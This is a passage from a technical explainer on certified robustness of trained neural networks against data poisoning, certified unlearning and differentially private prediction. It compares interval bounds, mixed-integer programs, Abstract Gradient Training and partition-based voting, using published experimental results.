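The solver helped only with the largest changes. At the smallest change, it took 19 seconds for each pass through 100 training points, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert and 0.04 for AGT. The networks had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. The direct form of IBP is exact for such networks when the test inputs are fixed, so it could replace the solver in the final step without loosening the certificate. MIBP-Cert's main advantage here is the narrower box from training.

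At the largest change, the paper also reports a spread between training runs of ±0.06 for MIBP-Cert and ±11.2 for FullCert, and cites this as evidence that MIBP-Cert is more stable. These figures are probably in different units. The test set has 200 examples, so one prediction changes the accuracy by half a percentage point, and a spread of 0.06 percentage points would be surprisingly small.

The solver can also handle realistic kinds of uncertainty that don't fit a simple range. Lorenz and colleagues used it on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, training a network to predict how often each person visited a doctor. Some people had declined to answer the questions about mental health. When each of these missing answers could take any valid value, 98.6% of the test predictions were certified stable. Allowing for missing answers to all the questions reduced this to 95.8%. When people might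 instead have overstated their mental health by one level, 91.5% were certified stable. The network's accuracy was only 56.3%, so many of the stable predictions were wrong.

### What a box loses even when its limits are exact

A test by Sosnin and colleagues shows how much precision is lost at different stages. They trained a classifier for 14 steps on 128 points from the half-moons (Two-Moons) dataset and allowed one label to flip. The classifier had ten weights and was linear in fixed features calculated from each point's coordinates. They computed the weight box in several ways and added up the widths of its ten ranges each time.

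| Method | Steps in each program | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | None | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program | 14 | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program with exact products | 1 | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program with exact products | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program with exact products | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Solving each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, reduced the width from 339.7 to 198.5. Covering all 14 steps in one program reduced it to 15.3. The single program includes the relations between the weights from one step to the next. It also requires the same label to be flipped throughout training, whereas separate programs allow a different flip in each one.

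The full program was also faster than the five-step version. This may be because each five-step program after the first starts from a box of possible weights, which loosens the solver's relaxations. Seven-step programs gave looser bounds than five-step ones, with a width of 65.1, perhaps because the solver reached its one-hour limit on more of the problems.

If at most one label can be flipped, there are 129 possible training sets, including the original. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier on each to check the results. Each lower and upper limit of the narrowest box was reached by some label flip, so no smaller box could contain all the possible weights. Even so, the box failed to certify some points on which all the classifiers agreed.

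The gap remains because the weights cannot all vary independently. One flip may push the first weight to its upper limit, while a different flip pushes the second to its lower limit. The box includes a classifier with both weights at these limits, and a prediction can fail the test because of that classifier even though no training set produces it.

The same thing happens in the small network when one example is removed. Removing the example with gradient 1 puts all eight weights at their lower limits, and removing the example with gradient 10 puts them all at their upper limits, so no narrower box would contain both results. But all the weights move by the same amount whichever example is removed. If each weight changes by s, the margin is 3 + 4.5s, which is smallest at the lower limit, s = −0.075. The true minimum is therefore 2.66, but the box guarantees only 1.94 because it also contains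 networks in which v₁₁ falls while v₂₁ rises.

A polytope can rule out these combinations. In this example, we only need to add limits on the differences v₁₁ − v₂₁ and v₁₂ − v₂₂, which always equal 0 and 1.5 respectively. The smallest margin is then 1.5 × 1.775 = 2.66, the true minimum. AGT's solver-based version can compute such limits by minimising and maximising any chosen linear combination of the final weights.

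How tight a certificate is depends on which linear combinations of the weights are bounded. For the half-moons classifier, the score for a test point is a linear combination of the ten weights, so minimising or maximising that score over all the allowed training runs gives an exact certificate for the point. The margin of a network with hidden layers is not linear in its weights, so a polytope with a few well-chosen limits may still leave a gap between the certified bound and the true minimum margin. Minimising the margin itself over the allowed training runs would remove that gap.

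The same box can be used for every test input, whereas a direct bound on the margin requires solving a new optimisation problem for each prediction. For the narrowest half-moons box, each of the 20 limits took an average of 162 seconds to compute. At that rate, certifying 1,000 predictions directly would take about 45 hours.

### Encoding training and testing together

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* applies this direct approach by encoding the choice of changed examples, every training step and the final predictions in a single mixed-integer program. Each example has a binary variable that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, and these variables can add up to at most n. The solver looks for the changes that cause the most errors on a test set. The program can certify one prediction if the test set contains only that prediction's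 input.

Training and testing are joined directly, without an intermediate box of weight bounds, so the joining step loses no precision. If the solver finishes, it has either found an allowed change that alters the prediction or proved that none exists. If it runs out of time, its best bound on the number of errors is still a sound certificate. These results still assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order.

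Arbitrary replacements are especially hard to encode. If any example could become any point in the input space, the solver has to use very wide ranges for all of them. The paper avoids this by separating the original examples from n new ones, so the originals keep their narrow ranges. It computes gradients for both groups and uses the switches to select which gradients enter each update.

Exact certification is still limited. In the experiments, every model was a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour for each problem. On a half-moons dataset with 100 training points, the solver proved it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more flips, it gave a sound bound that might not be exact. Earlier methods based on relaxations gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting tested. The paper attributes this to the small datasets,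 in which each altered example has a large influence.

For label flips, exhaustive retraining can also give exact answers when the budget is very small. There are about 4 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and according to the paper, its own search procedure can handle budgets of about this size by trying every combination. Allowing a fifth flip adds another 75 million. The exact program differs more from exhaustive retraining when the attacker can make continuous changes, because it is then impossible to retrain on every possible training set. In a regression problem with 320 training examples, the program found the worst way to alter 50 of the target values by up to 0.5 each, although the goal there was to disrupt training, not to change a particular prediction.

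In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can change only training labels and knows only what type of model the victim will use. They prove that finding the fewest label changes that would alter the classification of one test point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so they compute lower and upper bounds on this number instead.

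Exact certificates now exist for larger datasets, for idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. A simpler mathematical description called the neural tangent kernel describes the training of these networks exactly, and it approximates the training of real networks more closely as their layers get wider. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the kernel to express label flipping as a mixed-integer linear program. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds exact certificates in polynomial time for some strongly regularised versions of the problem, and applies them to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because real networks have finite width, a certificate for the idealised network may not hold for a real one unless someone also bounds the difference between their predictions.

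## What have prediction-level certificates achieved in tests?

Exact methods can certify training only for very small models, so the larger tests use the interval version of Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). Sosnin and colleagues applied it to four data poisoning problems and used the resulting weight boxes to bound how badly each model could perform on test inputs.

| Task | Dataset | Weights that could change | Passes through the data | Batch size |
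|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household power use | 2,049,280 records | All, in a network with 50 hidden neurons | 1 | 10,000 |
| Recognising MNIST digits | 60,000 images | All, in a linear model with 32 inputs | 3 | 60,000 |
| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | 97,477 images | The final dense layer | 2 | 6,000 |
| Predicting steering angles | 31,573 images | The dense layers | 2 | 10,000 |

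A dense layer connects each of its neurons to every value from the layer before.

These training runs are short. AGT's box can't shrink from one update to the next, so the number of updates limits what AGT can certify. The MNIST model had only three updates, and the household network had about 205. The retinal and steering networks were pretrained on other data, which the analysis treats as clean, so their certificates cover only the fine-tuning.

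### Power use, retinal scans and steering angles

The household network predicts a number, so its certificate is an upper limit on its average squared error rather than a guarantee about a class. The limit loosened when the attacker could alter more records or change each one by more, but it was still informative when the attacker could alter all 10,000 records in every batch. AGT's per-batch budget usually gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole dataset, but here the guarantee covers small changes to every record, because the attacker can already alter every record in each batch.

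Larger batches tightened the limit for a fixed number of altered records. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster, but it also made the limit loosen faster.

For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network to separate normal from abnormal images. They left out images of drusen, which are deposits under the retina and the rarest abnormality in the dataset. They then fine-tuned the network on batches that were half drusen images, and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with the drusen images.

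If the certified accuracy falls below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, the certificate can't rule out that fine-tuning on poisoned data made the network worse. This happened when the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, or a fifth of the drusen images, and when the attacker could change the pixels of about 500 images by more than 0.02 each. The paper's appendix gives the share of drusen images in each batch as 30% instead of half, in which case 600 would be a third of them.

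Sosnin and colleagues also simulated an attack by labelling a random selection of drusen images as healthy. The network's accuracy fell significantly but stayed within the certified limit. The limit must hold for the most harmful choice of images, so a random attack is little help in judging how loose it is.

The backdoor results were weak. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a set amount, both during fine-tuning and in the scan that the network later classified. With a limit of 0.009 per pixel, certified accuracy was below 50% even without any poisoned training data. Sosnin and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is highly susceptible to altered inputs. But loose bounds can also lower certified accuracy, and they note that a tighter method at prediction time would give stronger guarantees.

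The steering test used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from an image of the road. After training it on five videos, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned its dense layers on another video with difficult lighting. The attacker could change the recorded steering angles but not the images. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of altered angles and depended strongly on how far the attacker could change each one. The fine-tuning involved only a handful of updates, since it made two passes through the data in batches of 10,000 images.

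Flipped labels loosen the bounds especially strongly in classification. On a toy two-class problem, allowing five flipped labels loosened them about as much as allowing small changes to 200 inputs. In regression, a small change to a label usually matters less than a change of the same size to an input, because the input affects both the forward and backward passes of training, while the label affects only the backward pass.

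AGT added little computing time in most of these tests. Each PilotNet update took 53 seconds instead of 42, and each update of the household network took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12. The retinal network was an exception, at 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

### Why voting did better on MNIST

Interval bounds are loose for the usual loss function when there are many classes, so Sosnin and colleagues simplified the MNIST problem. They used principal component analysis to reduce each image to 32 numbers, then trained a linear model on those numbers. The attacker could flip labels but not alter images.

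In a comparison with published results for two other methods, AGT gave stronger guarantees than a form of randomised smoothing when the attacker could flip only a few labels. That form of smoothing works only for linear models and flipped labels. The other method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every setting.

DPA divides the training examples into many separate parts and trains a model on each. The models then vote on the class of a new input. Flipping one label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction is stable as long as the attacker flips fewer than

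(a − b)/2

labels. For example, suppose that 2,000 of 3,000 models vote for 7 and 600 vote for 1. The lead is 1,400 votes, so no attack that flips 699 labels or fewer can change the result.

This calculation needs no bound on the weights, because it assumes that a poisoned part can produce any model and counts that model's vote as lost. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as the models get deeper or train for longer, the conditions that cause the most trouble for AGT.

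However, DPA needs far more computation and memory. The MNIST results used 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours to train, whereas Sosnin and colleagues computed AGT's bounds in a few seconds. Splitting 60,000 images among 3,000 models also leaves only 20 for each, which can reduce accuracy. Because DPA certifies the vote of the whole ensemble, it can't certify a single, already-trained network. The comparison with AGT isn't exact, since the DPA models were larger than AGT's linear model and were trained with fewer restrictions.

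Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. If AGT could certify that flipping any single label leaves each model's vote unchanged, an attacker would need at least two flips to change a vote, and the guarantee in the example above would rise from 699 flips to 1,399. This would be difficult because AGT's bounds are loosest when there is little training data, and each of these models has only 20 images.

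### Keeping a model online after deletion requests

Many methods for certified unlearning limit the distance between the weights after deletion and the weights that full retraining would have produced. Sosnin and colleagues criticise this focus on distance, which alone does not determine whether a prediction changes. In the small network, raising both last-layer weights on h₁ by 1 is a change of length 1.41 and leaves the margin at 3, but a change of length 0.95 in the worst direction is enough to tie the classes.

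A stability certificate applies directly to a prediction. If AGT certifies a prediction as stable under 50 removals, a company could keep answering that query while up to 50 deletion requests are pending, then handle them all in one retraining. For queries without a certificate, it would have to retrain first or decline to answer.

In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to SISA, an existing unlearning method. SISA divides users' data among several models so that each deletion request affects only one model, which goes offline while it retrains. An attacker could therefore shut down the service by sending enough requests at once to hit every model. With 100 models and requests that fall on them at random, this would take about 520 requests on average. If each model could keep answering with up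 to 50 requests pending, it would take at least 5,100.

This remains a proposed use. The experiments measure how many predictions AGT can certify under deletion, but they don't run a service that receives deletion requests and keeps answering queries. Even when a prediction is stable, the network's weights stay the same until the company retrains it, so anyone who obtains them could still learn something about the deleted data.

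Deletion is easier to certify than replacement, because a new example could produce any gradient up to the clipping limit. Wicker and colleagues tested both cases:

- On Blobs, a set of 3,000 points drawn from two clusters, they certified most predictions for deletion budgets below 150.
- On the retinal scans, AGT could allow up to five times as many deletions as replacements.
- On film reviews, it could certify a similar share of predictions for about twice as many deletions as replacements.

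They also used a dataset of 5.5 million credit card records to find how large the batches had to be to certify at least 95% of test predictions with a budget of 50 changes. A four-layer network needed batches of more than a million records, which allows only about five updates per pass through the data. The test didn't account for how such large batches affect accuracy, so it doesn't show that the resulting network would be useful.

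### Private prediction and smooth sensitivity

Certified stability can also reduce the noise needed to protect training data. In private prediction, a company keeps its network secret and adds random noise to each answer to satisfy differential privacy. The smaller the privacy level ε, the less an answer can reveal about any one training example. For a two-class problem, the network outputs 1 or 0. The company adds noise to this number and answers class 1 if the result is above 0.5.

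The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is how much one example could change the output. The global sensitivity is the largest change between any two datasets that differ in one example. For two classes it is 1, because at least one such pair gives different answers. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. When ε is 2, this noise flips the answer 18% of the time.

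The local sensitivity measures only the effect of changes to the actual dataset, so it is 0 if no single change can alter the prediction. Leaving out the noise in that case can reveal information, because the amount of noise depends on the dataset. Suppose the service adds no noise with the actual dataset and always answers class 1, but would add noise if one particular example were different. If it ever answered class 2, an observer would know that the example was different.

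Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, solves this problem by also considering datasets that are further away. It is the largest value, over every number of changes n, of

e^(−βn) × Aₙ,

where Aₙ is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset within n changes of the actual one. The factor e^(−βn) gives less weight to distant datasets, and β controls how quickly the weight falls.

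Now suppose that AGT certifies a prediction as stable under any n replacements. Every dataset fewer than n changes away then has a local sensitivity of 0, because changing one more example still leaves it within the certified range. The sensitivity can first be above zero at a distance of n, where it is at most 1. The smooth sensitivity is therefore at most

e^(−βn).

The service can use this bound to set the scale of its noise. For example, it can draw the noise from a Cauchy distribution whose scale is 6/ε times the smooth sensitivity, with β no larger than ε/6. If ε is 2, β can be 1/3. For a prediction that is stable under 15 changes, the bound is then e^(−5), or about 0.0067, compared with a global sensitivity of 1, and the noise flips the answer 1.3% of the time.

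| Basis for the noise when ε = 2 | Sensitivity | Chance of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | 1 | 18% |
| Stable under 5 changes | 0.19 | 27% |
| Stable under 10 changes | 0.036 | 6.7% |
| Stable under 15 changes | 0.0067 | 1.3% |
| Stable under 30 changes | 0.000045 | 0.009% |

At this privacy level, stability under five changes is not enough to make the answers more reliable, because Cauchy noise produces large values more often than Laplace noise and the method multiplies the Cauchy noise's scale by 6. A prediction has to be stable under at least seven changes. Stronger privacy requires greater stability. If ε is 0.2, a prediction must be stable under 150 changes to bring the sensitivity down to 0.0067, and the noise still flips the answer 12% of the time.

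The 2024 paper uses a bound of e^(−2βn), which allows less noise. Sosnin and colleagues later give the more cautious e^(−βn) used here.

AGT needs a separate training run for each value of n. Wicker and colleagues found that fewer than ten values gave most of the benefit. For each query, they find the largest of these values at which the prediction is certified stable. Gaps between the values can undermine the privacy guarantee, because the bound on smooth sensitivity used to set the noise must change gradually from one dataset to the next. Sosnin and colleagues say that any upper bound can be used. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) includes the gradual-change condition in its proof, allowing the bound to change by a factor of at most e^β when one example changes.

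Suppose someone runs AGT only for 5 and 10 changes. A prediction may be certifiable at 10 changes for one dataset but at only 9 for a neighbouring dataset, which then has to use the bound for 5. With β = 1/3, the two bounds differ by a factor of 5.3, although the condition allows only 1.4. Running AGT for every whole number of changes up to some maximum avoids these jumps. Sosnin and colleagues used every value from 1 to 100 in their test on Blobs.

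### Accuracy with less noise

Wicker and colleagues, and later Sosnin and colleagues, tested private prediction on Blobs, the retinal scans and the IMDB film reviews. In the later results, smooth sensitivity kept accuracy close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than global sensitivity required. The benefit was greatest on Blobs, where the classes are well separated, and on IMDB, which has a large training set.

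On Blobs, the sensitivity bound was close to 1 near the boundary between the classes and fell exponentially with distance from it. The method therefore adds the most noise to borderline cases, where the network is already least reliable. Average accuracy could be high even if people whose cases are hardest to classify get poor answers.

For the retinal scans, the goal was to protect the 7,754 drusen images used for fine-tuning. As ε fell, noise based on global sensitivity quickly reduced accuracy towards 50%, the level of random guessing. Noise based on smooth sensitivity kept accuracy high at values of ε up to ten times smaller. For small numbers of changes, Wicker and colleagues certified well over 90% of the test predictions as stable. Stronger gradient clipping increased this share but made the network less accurate. Its accuracy on drusen images ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending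 largely on the clipping.

The IMDB test used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn each review into 768 numbers. A small network with 100 hidden neurons then learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones with nearly 80% accuracy. Wicker and colleagues certified some of its predictions for up to 50 changes. The share of certified predictions fell as training continued, so stopping early gave stronger guarantees but a less accurate network.

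Each ε in these tests applies to a single answer, but privacy losses add up when a service answers many queries from the same data. Under the basic rule for combining them, 100 answers at ε = 2 have a total ε of 200, which offers almost no protection. A busy service would need to limit the number of queries or use a much smaller ε for each answer. A smaller ε requires predictions that are stable under many more changes.

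### Regression and released weights

Ghitu and Wicker extended private prediction to regression, where an output can change by any amount. The global sensitivity may therefore be infinite, in which case the standard method can't set a finite amount of noise. AGT can still give a finite bound because it limits how far the weights can move during training, which limits how much the output can change.

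They tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that predicts house prices in California. At ε = 1, its average error was 4.5 times lower than with noise based on global sensitivity. The bound on smooth sensitivity fell from about 6 with batches of 250 records to 0.4 with batches of 4,000 and 0.08 when every batch contained all 16,512 training records. On a simpler linear problem, replacing intervals with an exact solver reduced the bound from 0.25 to 0.015.

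As on MNIST, dividing the data among several models worked better. The most accurate method in this comparison was a version of PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which trains a model on each part of the data and adds noise to their average prediction. One training example affects only one model, so it has little effect on the average. When Ghitu and Wicker allowed a small probability that the privacy guarantee would fail, the best method combined PATE and AGT, similar to the combination Sosnin and colleagues suggested for poisoning.

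Ghitu and Wicker also used AGT to release the weights themselves. Their method, Abstract Gradient Sampling, adds noise to the trained weights, with the amount based on the size of AGT's boxes. Anyone can then use the released model any number of times without further loss of privacy. However, the required noise grows with the number of weights, so the main tests used very small models. The classifier for IMDB reviews had 18 weights, and the one for the first five MNIST digits had 45.

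### The scale of the tests

The deepest network in AGT's tests was PilotNet, which has convolutional layers of four sizes followed by several dense layers. Only the dense layers could change, and the certificate bounded the average error but did not guarantee individual predictions. The credit card dataset was the largest, with 5.5 million records, although its networks had only 128 neurons in each hidden layer.

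Training runs were longest for some of the smallest networks. The California network had 641 weights and trained for 330 updates. With the largest batches, each update was a full pass through the data. One pass through the household data with batches of 100, the smallest that Sosnin and colleagues used, would take about 20,000 updates, but smaller batches gave looser bounds. In the 2024 IMDB test, a network with about 77,000 weights trained for 50 passes, but each pass had two updates because the batches contained 20,000 reviews.

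These tests use language models mainly to produce fixed inputs for other networks. GPT-2's weights didn't change during the IMDB training, so AGT had to bound only the small network that used its output. This is sound if the private or poisoned data played no part in training GPT-2, but it wouldn't be enough for deleting a document that GPT-2 had learned from.

Ghitu and Wicker's 2026 tests also did not apply AGT to the language model itself. For IMDB, they used a fixed sentence encoder, a language model that turns each text into 768 numbers, and reduced those to eight before training the classifier. Under a strict privacy guarantee with no allowance for failure, the released classifier was about as accurate as one trained without privacy once ε reached 5. A carefully tuned version of the standard method, which adds noise to the gradients during training, reached that accuracy even at ε =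 1.

In another test, on short film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, they also fine-tuned the encoder. They protected that step by adding noise to its gradients and used AGT only for the final 18-weight classifier. This combination came within 4 percentage points of the 94.3% accuracy of fine-tuning without privacy. In most settings, protecting the whole model with gradient noise worked better than the combination. The combination did best with only 10,000 training sentences.

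Ghitu and Wicker conclude that their method is better suited to training compact models, or the small trainable part of a larger one, than to training a deep network in full. They estimate that each run of AGT takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Fewer than ten runs are usually enough, but the total is at least ten times the computation of ordinary training.
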